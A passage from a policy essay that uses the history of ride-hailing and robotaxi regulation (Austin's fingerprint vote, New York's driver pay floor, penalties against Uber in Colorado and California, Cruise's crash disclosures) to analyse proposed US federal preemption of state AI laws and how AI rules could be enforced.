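A campaign group backed by the two companies collected more than 65,000 signatures for a replacement ordinance without the fingerprint rule. The council declined to adopt it, so it went to the voters on 7 May 2016. The companies reportedly spent between $8 million and more than $10 million, many times what their opponents had, and lost by 56% to 44%. About 39,000 people voted for the companies' ordinance, so even by the lower estimate the companies spent roughly $200 a vote.

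Uber and Lyft stopped service in Austin two days later. Robert Hampshire and colleagues then surveyed 1,840 people who had used them and asked how they now made the same kind of trip. Of these, 42% used another ride-hailing service, 41% drove themselves, and only 3% had switched to public transport. About 9% said they had bought a car because of the suspension. The respondents were not a random sample, so the shares may not hold for the whole city. Still, the answers suggest that the vote hurt some passengers and put more private cars on the road.

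The Austin case also showed that ride-hailing could continue under a fingerprint rule. Several smaller companies, including the local non-profit RideAustin, moved in and accepted the rule. They were less reliable than the companies they replaced, and two of their apps failed on a rainy Saturday during the city's big festival in March 2017.

Uber and Lyft took their case to the state legislature, which in May 2017 passed a law nullifying the ride-hailing rules of Austin and every other Texas city. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May, and both companies returned to Austin the same day. The law requires a company to check its drivers' criminal records but doesn't require fingerprints. It puts the state's licensing department in charge and leaves cities little say except over pick-ups at their airports.

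Supporters of the Texas law said that a driver might pass through several cities in one evening, each with its own rules. That is a good reason to have one driver check for the whole state, but a poor reason to stop a city from charging a fee for rides in its crowded centre, because the fee doesn't require a driver to carry a different licence in the next town. The law took both powers away from cities. It also overrode a vote that the companies had asked for and lost a year earlier.

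By one count, 42 of the 48 states with ride-hailing laws by June 2017 overrode local rules. San Francisco, where ride-hailing had slowed traffic, couldn't limit the number of cars because the state regulated the companies. The city needed a state law, passed in 2018, to tax the rides.

A state can preempt city rules on better terms than Texas did when it replaced Austin's rule with a weaker one. Seattle set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers in 2020. In 2022 Washington State barred its cities from writing new rules of this kind, but it also set minimum pay for drivers across the state, with higher rates in Seattle. Drivers outside Seattle gained a protection that no city had given them.

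### New York City's cap and pay floor

When the state legislature opened the rest of the state to ride-hailing in 2017, it left New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission in charge within the city. The commission already licensed every driver and car that carried passengers for pay, so it brought Uber into its existing system.

In August 2018 the city stopped issuing new licences for ride-hailing cars, except for wheelchair-accessible ones. In December the commission set a minimum that companies had to pay drivers for each trip, starting in February 2019:

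pay = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) ÷ 0.58

The 0.58 is the share of working time that drivers spent with a passenger. Dividing by it raises the pay for each trip to cover some of the waiting before it. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the sum in brackets is $13.34, and dividing it by 0.58 gives $23. Over a whole shift, the mileage component covers petrol and the car, and the time component comes to $17.22 for every hour worked, including time spent waiting, for which California's Proposition 22 guarantees no pay.

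James Parrott and Michael Reich, economists who studied driver pay for the city before it set the floor, estimated that 85% of drivers were earning less. As a side effect, the formula lets companies lower their costs by keeping idle drivers off the road. If drivers spend 70% of their time with a passenger and the city updates the figure, the minimum for the same trip falls to about $19. Lyft began limiting how many drivers could log on at quiet times in June 2019, and Uber followed in September. Drivers who could log on earned more per trip, but some others couldn't work when they wanted to, and flexible hours had been the companies' main argument for treating drivers as contractors.

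The cap did less to reduce traffic. A city study published in June 2019 found that ride-hailing cars made up nearly 30% of traffic in the busiest part of Manhattan and drove without a passenger 41% of the time. The cap stopped more cars from being added but didn't remove any already on the road. It also left existing holders with licences that newcomers couldn't get, as the medallion system had.

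The city that kept its power could see that drivers were underpaid, write a rule, watch the companies adapt and change the rule again, though this didn't solve every problem. Austin could have revised its fingerprint rule in the same way if the rule had proved useless or too costly.

### What Washington has proposed for AI

President Trump started the latest dispute over state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order told White House staff to recommend a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (EducationCounsel, 2025) says the recommendation would leave state child-safety protections in place. The order also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't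 repeal a state law by order, and Colorado and Illinois both enacted AI laws within seven months of this one.

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar states and cities from having laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against discrimination, and people could still sue under common law. States could also regulate how companies offer and use AI products once a model is available.

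In return, the draft would have created federal duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and a system of licensed outside auditors. Those duties applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bar on state laws covered every model. The draft treats the recruitment-software firm that fine-tunes a rented model on past hiring decisions as the developer of the fine-tuned model. A state could no longer have made the firm check its training data for bias before release, and the new federal duties wouldn't have applied to it either.

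People disagreed about which state laws the draft would preempt. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office listed California's law on disclosing training data, part of another on watermarks, and the three frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which it said the draft would "federalize". Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who criticised the leaked Anthropic bill, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft would almost certainly also preempt a Texas law against building AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's new law on automated decisions. The Colorado example is debatable, since an employer's notice to a rejected applicant plainly concerns use, though the law's demands on the software firm are more likely to be preempted.

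Bullock nevertheless considers the draft's federal rules the best anyone had proposed, because of the limits on what state governments can do. In California, he says, xAI has satisfied SB 53 with a vague framework. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its yearly audits, so he expects auditors there to compete on leniency, and he later expected the same under Anthropic's draft. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licence of a lax one.

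He also cites an episode from 12 June, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Congress had not written those powers with AI models in mind, and the company had no proper chance to contest the decision. Bullock argues that without a statute, the federal government will keep improvising.

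He still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. He reasoned that states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and that the bar would stop them for three years, during which the dangers will probably grow. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor on AI rules into a ceiling.

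### The FRONTIER Act's narrower bar

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced part of it as a bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reports. The sponsors evidently use "new" to mean any duty beyond the federal ones, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word alone could also mean that older state duties survive.

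States would keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, their laws protecting children, and control over the AI their agencies buy. Their attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules, much as states may enforce car standards identical to the federal ones. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption.

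Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. That is a fair argument for the companies that build the largest models, because they sell the same model in every state. Three slightly different deadlines for reporting the same incident add work without adding safety.

The bill leaves a gap below those companies. It requires a developer to publish a safety framework only if the developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. The bar on state laws also applies to developers below those thresholds. A company that spent $40 million on a small model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon would have no duties under the bill, and California couldn't require it to disclose the danger. The federal official in charge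 could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so couldn't extend the bill's duties to such a company by regulation.

The June draft's bar would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, which would have forced lawmakers to look at the results. The FRONTIER Act's bar covers far fewer laws but has no end date, so any mistake in it would last until Congress passed a correction.

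### The Senate draft, the Accord and the outline

In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further on safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on congressional aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models, subject to a challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it would override three statutes or hundreds.

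On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A voluntary agreement does not override state law, but it could weaken the case for passing one, because a company that already has an auditor can tell a legislature that a requirement is unnecessary. The audits under the Accord begin more than a year before those in Illinois, but a company could stop them without breaking any law that requires them.

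On 19 November three House members offered an outline of a SAFE AI Act as an alternative to preemption. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and would give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could add stronger protections. Federal car standards, by contrast, prevent states from setting stronger ones.

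| Proposal | What states could still do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Everything, though the Justice Department may sue; the law it seeks would spare child safety | Signed; Congress has not passed the law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Enforce general laws and regulate deployment and use, but not model development for three years | Never introduced in that form; the FRONTIER Act reworks part of it |
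| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Regulate use, protect children, control their own purchases, and help enforce the federal rules | Introduced; not passed |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unclear without a text | Not enacted |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Everything | Signed; auditors due by 31 December |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Everything, including stricter rules than the federal ones | Outline only |

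Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Until then, states may regulate both models and uses.

### Is a chatbot safety test a rule on development or on use?

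Suppose a state passes a law on companion chatbots, services like Character.AI that people talk to for company. Before offering one to residents, a provider must run 1,000 simulated conversations in which the user mentions suicide. The chatbot must respond safely in at least 990 of them, for example by giving the number of a crisis line.

One company builds its chatbot on a rented model. In the test, the model responds safely in 940 conversations and fails in 60. The company adds a filter, a separate program that replaces the chatbot's reply when it finds signs of suicidal thoughts. The filter catches 52 of the 60 failures, so the service now passes with 992 safe conversations. The company hasn't changed the model's parameters, and the model's developer made it available to customers long before. Under the June draft, development ends when a model is made available to customers, so for this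 company the state's test is a rule on use and would survive.

A competitor fine-tunes the same rented model to give its characters more personality. Under the draft, the competitor is the developer of a fine-tuned model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The draft defines development to include deciding, before release, whether a model meets a safety threshold, which is very close to what the state requires. But the draft also leaves in place state laws on offering a service that contains a model, and the state's test fits that description equally well, so a court would have to decide which provision applies.

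Now suppose the state adds a test for whether the chatbot, over weeks of conversation, discourages people from seeing their friends. A filter can't catch this in any single message, and the companies find that only retraining the model helps. The law's text still covers only services, but companies can't comply without changing how they train the model. Bullock expects that courts would look at this practical effect. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of meat from pigs too weak to walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. The friendship test would fall on that reasoning. Bullock says the same reasoning makes it uncertain whether state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's, would survive.

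California's 19-point inspection of ride-hailing cars depended on a similar distinction. The state could bar a car with worn brakes from carrying passengers, because the driver could replace the pads. If the inspection had demanded a shorter stopping distance than the car was built for, it would in effect have been a design standard, which federal law would have preempted.

The FRONTIER Act would leave all three versions of the chatbot test in place. Like SB 53, the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause the mass harm. A chatbot that fails suicidal users one at a time doesn't fit that definition, however many it fails. A state law that protected only children would have a further exemption. The federal law that the executive order asks for would also leave the children's version in place, but it could override a version that covered adults.

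A state that wants its law to survive any of these bills should therefore test the finished service and let companies choose how to pass. This is usually the better test anyway, because it covers the filter as well as the model. The approach fails when the fault lies in the training and nothing added afterwards can correct it, which is the case supporters of model-based regulation worry about most. Under the June draft, states would have had no power over that fault for three years, and the federal duties would have covered it only for the largest models and catastrophic harms.

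## Whether the rules can be enforced

A state's chatbot test could survive every bill in Congress and still achieve nothing if nobody checks that companies run it honestly. To enforce a law, a regulator has to know whom it covers, see what they do, and impose penalties that change their behaviour. Ride-hailing regulators seldom had trouble identifying the companies, because the apps had to be visible to attract passengers. They had much more trouble finding out what the companies did and imposing penalties that changed their behaviour.

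### Fifty-seven drivers in Colorado

Colorado's 2014 law required each ride-hailing company to check its drivers' criminal records and driving histories, and to turn away anyone with a felony conviction, a drunk-driving offence or certain other offences. Companies could use government fingerprint checks or hire a private firm, and Uber did the latter. Doug Dean, director of the state's Public Utilities Commission, recalled in CPR News' *Colorado Fines Uber $8.9M For Lax Driver Background Checks* that Uber had called its checks better than fingerprinting.

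The state began to test that claim because of a police tip, not a routine inspection. Officers in Vail told the commission about an Uber driver accused of assaulting a passenger in 2016. The commission then asked Uber for its records on any driver accused of, arrested for or convicted of a disqualifying crime. By Dean's account, Uber refused until the commission threatened to fine it. Uber then handed over 107 records, and investigators found that 57 of the drivers should not have been working. These figures don't show the share of unfit drivers in Uber's whole workforce, because the state had asked only about drivers already under suspicion.

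According to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission, 12 of the drivers had felony convictions and 17 had major traffic violations such as drunk driving. Uber's checks had missed the aliases of one driver, a habitual offender who had once escaped from state custody. Investigators could find these problems only because the state had its own crime database and court records to compare with Uber's files.

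Uber blamed a "process error" that affected a small number of drivers, and said it had itself reported the error to the commission. That second claim is hard to reconcile with Dean's account of how the state got the records.

BizWest (2017) reports that the commission also looked at Lyft and found no problems with its background checks. Both companies worked under the same law, so the difference probably came from how each ran its checks. One review doesn't prove that Lyft's checks were sound everywhere, and that same year Massachusetts rejected thousands of drivers whom the companies had approved.

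In November 2017 the commission's staff proposed a penalty of $2,500 for every day that each disqualified driver had worked. They counted 3,570 violations, which comes to about $8.9 million, the largest penalty the commission had ever issued. Uber contested it, and in May 2018, after negotiations, staff dropped about half of the violations, which reduced the penalty to $4.4 million. In July a judge rejected five of Uber's six legal arguments, including its claim that the law didn't allow a separate penalty for each day.

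The state was therefore in a strong bargaining position when it settled that autumn. Commission staff agreed to drop the whole penalty, which had grown to about $5.6 million with later citations. In return, Uber would spend about $2.4 million a year on extra checks and other safety measures in Colorado. The Colorado Sun (2018) reported that Uber would pay none of the original fine. As of January 2019, the commission had not made a final decision on the settlement.

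Under the settlement, Uber would check drivers every year instead of every five years as the law required. That would protect passengers better than a payment to the state treasury. But Uber had announced yearly checks across the country in April 2018, six months before the settlement became public, so the settlement mostly made an existing company practice binding in Colorado. Lyft and other competitors did not have to check their drivers yearly.

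The daily rate was high enough to deter violations. Suppose, for illustration, that a disqualified driver completes ten trips a day and Uber keeps $5 from each. Uber gains $50 a day by leaving the driver on the app, and the daily penalty is fifty times as much. Keeping the driver therefore loses money on average once the chance of paying the penalty is above one in fifty. But the rate makes little difference if companies expect staff to waive the penalty.

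The state unit that investigated Uber had only four criminal investigators, who were also responsible for other passenger carriers, household movers and towing companies.

### Trip records and assault reports in California

California asked for much more information than Colorado did. Its 2013 permit required each company to file a yearly report detailing every trip, but a footnote in the 2013 decision let the companies file these records in confidence. When Erhardt and colleagues measured ride-hailing's effect on San Francisco's traffic, they had to infer trips from the cars that vanished from the apps, although the state's Public Utilities Commission was already collecting trip records. According to a filing on the website of San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA 2021), this secrecy had stopped public bodies from assessing ride-hailing and enforcing state and local laws.

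In 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission ended automatic confidentiality for ride-hailing companies' data, partly because the industry had matured and had little real competition. Companies then had to justify each request for secrecy. The commission's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025) rejected most of their requests for 2021 to 2024. It ordered them to publish fares, times rounded to the half-hour, and the census block where each trip began and ended, but not drivers' names or exact locations.

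Lyft appealed, and in July 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission agreed to reconsider. Its *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026) explains that the commission had used the wrong legal test. The commission had accepted that the trip data were a trade secret, and state law lets it disclose a trade secret only if whoever wants the data shows that keeping it secret would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The commission will also look again at passengers' privacy, which is a fair concern because a single late-night trip on a quiet street could identify the passenger.

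Thirteen years after the first ride-hailing permits, the regulator has the trip data, but the city where the traffic occurs is still arguing for access to it. AI laws could lead to the same dispute. Illinois, for example, will let developers publish redacted copies of their audit reports, and someone will have to decide what they may remove.

A separate dispute began after Uber published a safety report in December 2019 with a count of 5,981 claims of sexual assault and harassment in the United States over two years. Two weeks later, a judge at the commission ordered Uber to file the date, place and circumstances of each California incident, and the names and contact details of witnesses.

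Uber objected that the witnesses could include victims, and that disclosure might endanger them and discourage others from coming forward. Those were good objections to the first order, which required Uber to share its answers with the other parties to the case. In January 2020 the judge changed the order to let Uber file the sensitive details under seal. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting the Settlement Agreement* (2021) records that Uber still refused.

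In December 2020 the judge fined Uber $59 million. Uber said this would have a "chilling effect" on other companies considering publishing reports, according to ABC News' *California hits Uber with $59 million fine over sex assault data* (2020). A year later the California Public Utilities Commission (2021) approved a settlement in which Uber agreed to pay $9 million to help victims and prevent violence, plus a fine of $150,000, about a quarter of one per cent of the original. Uber also agreed to give the commission data on assaults from then on, with codes in place of survivors' names.

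California did better than Colorado here because it got the information it had asked for and some money. Uber's complaint that the judge's questions would discourage companies from publishing data had some merit, since a company that had published nothing would have given the judge less to ask about. Requiring every company to report the same figures removes that advantage. AI laws that require incident reports do this only for the largest developers, so smaller ones can still avoid questions by publishing nothing.

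Even the 19-point car inspection, the most concrete rule in the permit, took years to enforce. Under an agreement in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TEB-001* (February 2026), Uber would pay $3.5 million over its compliance with the inspection rule between September 2019 and August 2022. The resolution came more than three years after that period ended.

### What Portland could and couldn't measure

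Uber denied 29 ride requests from Portland's enforcement officers after it started operating there without a permit in December 2014, but the city imposed no penalty, according to Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks to Dodge a Lot of Its Regulators* (2017).

The city legalised ride-hailing in 2015, and a year later its auditor examined how well the Transportation Bureau was supervising Uber, Lyft and the taxis. The bureau had dealt with public safety and competition, but it couldn't tell whether passengers were getting the service the council wanted, because its data were incomplete and unreliable.

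The follow-up, the Portland City Auditor's *Transportation Bureau has implemented most audit recommendations for private for hire vehicles* (2020), found that safety enforcement had improved further. The bureau now aimed to inspect at least 30% of drivers at random each year and to have 95% of them comply with the rules. The city could use these inspections to find bad drivers without waiting for a call from the police.

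Service remained the weak point in enforcement. Since 2017 the city had required companies to report rides that they or their drivers cancelled separately from those that passengers cancelled, but Uber and Lyft still weren't doing so. A combined total could hide a pattern that separate figures would show, such as drivers often cancelling on people from one neighbourhood. The bureau had found that all areas of the city had service and that average waits were short, but nobody had studied unequal service in depth since 2015, and concerns about long waits for wheelchair users persisted. Some small taxi companies couldn't produce the data, and the bureau chose to help them instead of penalising them.

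Colorado's new AI law could leave the same gap. An investigator can check whether an employer posted its notice and explained its rejections within 30 days, but may have no record of whether the hiring tool rejects more women than men, because the legislature dropped the impact assessments. The state could therefore report high compliance without detecting the discrimination that prompted the first law.

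### AI enforcement up to December 2026

Regulators have so far made little use of the new AI laws. In the EU, the only publicly known formal step under the model rules is a set of information requests that the Commission's AI Office sent in August, and no fine has followed. The office's evaluation unit began with 36 people. The duties for high-risk uses don't apply until the end of 2027.

California's SB 53 is the only American frontier AI law in force, and the state has announced no penalty under it. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect the same day, and the legislature budgeted two-fifths of one job for it.

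Officials took their strongest actions of 2026 under older laws. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Alabama used its investigative powers against OpenAI, and California sued the company. Officials can use older laws right away, and they and the courts already know them. But these laws are blunt, and a company can't easily learn from them in advance what it has to do.

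The penalties in the new laws vary widely. Suppose a developer with revenue of $5 billion a year, or about $96 million a week, skips a test that it promised in its safety framework. It releases its model a week early and earns 5% more that week, or $4.8 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the company still gains $3.8 million even if the state is certain to catch it. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which here is $150 million. A chance of about one in thirty of paying that maximum would be enough to cancel the gain.

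The example overstates the EU's deterrent, because regulators seldom impose the maximum, and Uber's record in Colorado and California shows how much a penalty can shrink before a settlement. It may also understate the deterrent in California, where the company could have committed several violations and would face bad publicity. Still, a high maximum gives investigators leverage in settlement talks, and even good investigators can't exceed a low one.

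### How many parties to watch

The three positions on AI regulation would give enforcers very different workloads.

| Rule attached to | Whom the regulator supervises | Rough number | Who might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, by research spending | The largest AI developers | Five to ten in the United States | Employees, or outsiders who suffer the harm |
| Model, above 10^26 operations | Mostly the same developers | A similar handful | Outside testers, once the model is available |
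| Service | Firms that build on models | Thousands | Customers and competitors |
| Use | Employers, landlords, lenders and others | Every one that uses a covered tool | The person affected, if someone tells her about the tool |

Regulators have few models and companies to track, which favours rules on them, but a short list can hide how much there is to supervise. Colorado's commission had only a few ride-hailing companies to supervise and still learned about the unfit drivers through the Vail police, because each company had a whole workforce of drivers. An AI laboratory has agents as well as staff, and METR needed AI tools to read the transcripts from one incident. A few dozen officials can keep track of which companies exist, but they need help from auditors, employees and the companies' own records to watch what happens inside them.

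As in Colorado, outsiders noticed the Hugging Face attack first. Whistleblower protection and incident reports exist for this reason, and they help a small agency more than extra powers it has no time to use.

Rules on the many users of AI are easier to enforce if the regulator starts with a company that has records of them. In 2017 Colorado found 57 individual drivers by demanding records from one company. An attorney general who suspected that a hiring tool was unfair could similarly demand a list of the employers that bought it from the recruitment-software firm. Regulators of uses can also draw on existing staff, since bank examiners and insurance regulators already visit many of the firms that use AI. Small landlords don't get such visits, so enforcement against them depends on complaints. A tenant can complain only if a notice told her that software had scored her, which makes the notice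 a tool of enforcement. Under Colorado's law, however, she can't sue over a missing notice herself and has to rely on the attorney general to act.

### Open-weight models

A rule on models or companies works best when the developer keeps control of its model. Anthropic could comply with the Commerce Department's order in June because Fable 5 ran on servers that the company controlled or could switch off. The same order to the publisher of an open-weight model would have stopped new downloads from the publisher's own page but would not have affected copies already on other people's computers.

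How much that matters depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that they run three months behind, though the delay for a particular dangerous ability, such as help with a biological weapon, could be longer or shorter. The argument that compute thresholds give people time to prepare other defences depends on that delay, and three months would not give them long.

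The lag between closed and open-weight models is especially short compared with the time enforcement takes. California took two years to settle its demand for Uber's assault data, from the first order to the final agreement. If the lag were three months, open-weight models would match the closed models available at the start of such a case 21 months before it ended. A penalty at the end could still punish the developer, but the ability in dispute would be freely available from several others.

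Rules are also harder to enforce against foreign developers. A California fine has little effect on a company with no business or assets in the state. The EU has more leverage because it can restrict a model's access to its market, which matters to any developer that wants to sell to European firms. A developer that gives its model away and earns its money elsewhere can ignore that threat. Even where the EU wins, it can press hosting sites to remove the model's files but has no way to find everyone who saved them.

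Open-weight models are easier to supervise in one respect, because anyone can download and test them, with the safeguards on or removed, without asking the developer. The EU's evaluators need cooperation or a formal order to look closely at a closed model, but they could start testing an open one as soon as it is published. They still can't see how the developer trained it, what the developer found in its own tests, or what people do with the copies.

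A duty on the developer cannot keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading once it is released. Supporters of model-based regulation have long said so, and a short lag would strengthen their case for testing before release. It would also expose the limit of testing, because a rule in the United States and Europe binds only the developers who choose to obey it, and one release by a developer elsewhere is enough to make the dangerous ability available to everybody.

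Rules on frontier companies still have some value. When a large developer reports that its unreleased model can do something new and dangerous, governments learn roughly what to expect from open-weight models later. They could use the warning to tighten screening of orders for biological materials or to alert hospitals to a new kind of cyberattack. Some of these steps take weeks and others take years, so the warning helps most if officials have already prepared.

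### What rules on use can still reach

Suppose the recruitment-software firm stops renting a model and installs an open-weight one on its own computers. The model's developer has no control over the result, and the frontier laws don't apply to the firm. The firm's and the employer's duties under Colorado's law stay the same. An investigator can test the tool without knowing which model it uses, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year career gap and comparing the scores.

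The employer does lose some information when the model changes. The firm has to describe the training data only as far as it knows, and it may know very little about a model it downloaded for free. Chae and colleagues found that only about a fifth of popular open-weight models mention an acceptable-use policy, which suggests that the publisher often won't be much help either. An employer that wants better answers would have to require them in the contract or choose another tool.

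Regulators can also enforce use-based rules through the parties around a business, whichever model it uses. If a tenant-screening firm ignores the law, the attorney general can turn to the landlords who bought the service, who have duties of their own and more to lose locally than an overseas developer.

Use-based rules are much harder to enforce when the user is hiding. A fraudster at home has no permit or customer list and will not post a notice, though police can still prosecute the fraud. Controls on laboratories and suppliers still work against biological weapons, whichever model the attacker downloads. But if someone finds a way to make such a weapon using only unregulated materials, regulators enforcing use-based rules have nothing to inspect until the harm is done.

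## When the vehicle is also the driver

Ride-hailing regulators could usually deal with a human driver. Colorado traced 57 unfit drivers, California made drivers have their cars inspected, and police could ticket whoever was at the wheel. A robotaxi has no human driver, so when police in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had no one to ticket.

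Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, writes the driving software, and in most of its cities it also runs the fleet and the app. One company does most of what the carmaker, the driver and Uber used to do between them. Robotaxis are the closest test of the dispute over AI rules because the regulated product is itself AI and makes the decisions during the ride.

### Two permits in California

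California splits supervision of robotaxis between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, issues the permit for the driving system. A company first tests its cars with a person ready to take over, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit to offer them to the public. It has to name the roads and conditions its cars can handle, show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and certify that the cars meet federal standards or have an exemption. The DMV can suspend the permit if the cars are unsafe or if the company misleads the agency.

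To charge passengers, the company needs a second permit, from the Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses Uber and Lyft. The commission requires the DMV permit first and leaves the quality of the driving to the DMV. The company must tell the commission how it will look after passengers when there is no driver, for example if a stranger tries to get into the car. It must also report regularly on its trips, including those for wheelchair users.

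Cities issue neither permit. San Francisco can close a street for a parade or mark a loading zone, but it can't bar a robotaxi company, limit its fleet or set its hours.

The city had little say over the robotaxis on its streets. In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge fares anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, even though the city's fire chief had complained that robotaxis had obstructed her crews dozens of times that year. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

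### What Cruise told its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

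Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they briefed officials the next day.

| Agency | What Cruise first told it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Played a video, which the DMV says ended when the car first stopped | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Described the crash by phone and left out the dragging | Suspended its own permits, then settled for $112,500 in 2024 |
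| NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator | Played the video, then filed written reports that left out the dragging | Opened an investigation in October 2023 and settled for $1.5 million in 2024 |
| US Justice Department | Not part of the briefings | Settled for $500,000 in November 2024, when Cruise admitted filing a false report |

The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to show all of it, that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the playback for some officials, and that nobody had told the officials in words what the car had done.

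The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. The suspension had a much larger effect. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days, recalled all 950 of them for a software repair in November, and had not restored its driverless service when General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) count the Cruise crash as one of two that shut down whole self-driving programmes. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

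This case partly supports company-based regulation. Cruise could fix its software in weeks but could not restore its credibility, and the DMV cited both the danger of the cars and the company's misleading account. Yet the DMV suspended a permit for a driving system, so California was able to punish the company's conduct through a rule attached to the product. It also helped that several agencies were asking questions, because the DMV learned what had happened from one of the others.

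### Cars without a steering wheel

Federal car standards were written for cars with human drivers. On 30 July 2026 Zoox, which Amazon owns, became the first company to get an exemption from some of them for a commercial robotaxi. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco under an earlier exemption for demonstrations. The new one applies only to the vehicle, so Zoox also needs both California permits to charge fares in San Francisco.

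Reason worries that the first company to receive an exemption will shape the rules, since NHTSA plans to let its oversight "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". That could happen, but any rival can apply for an exemption, which makes one much less valuable than a New York taxi medallion, and NHTSA is simplifying the application.

Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, already met every federal standard that applied, and put a small number on the road in Austin on 3 September. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards didn't apply. The notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), gives an estimate of 1,000 vehicles involved and makes no finding against the company. Ann Carlson, who used to run NHTSA, called the inquiry a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with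 Tesla" (quoted in Bode).

Tesla's reading has some logic, because a rule about where a driver puts his foot makes little sense without a driver. But Claims Journal reports that in June the agency had proposed removing the manual brake pedal requirement for cars that people will never drive, which would be largely unnecessary if the requirement already didn't apply to them.

NHTSA's other plan matters more for who regulates the ride. The agency wants to list "behavioral competencies", the things a self-driving car must be able to do on the road, with a test for each. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants the tests to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know whether its vehicle passes. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A $5 million consortium will recommend a national safety standard to replace what the agency calls a "patchwork"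 of state regulations.

Making the driver part of the vehicle would move the old boundary between federal and state power. Driving would become an aspect of the vehicle's performance, on which federal standards override state ones.

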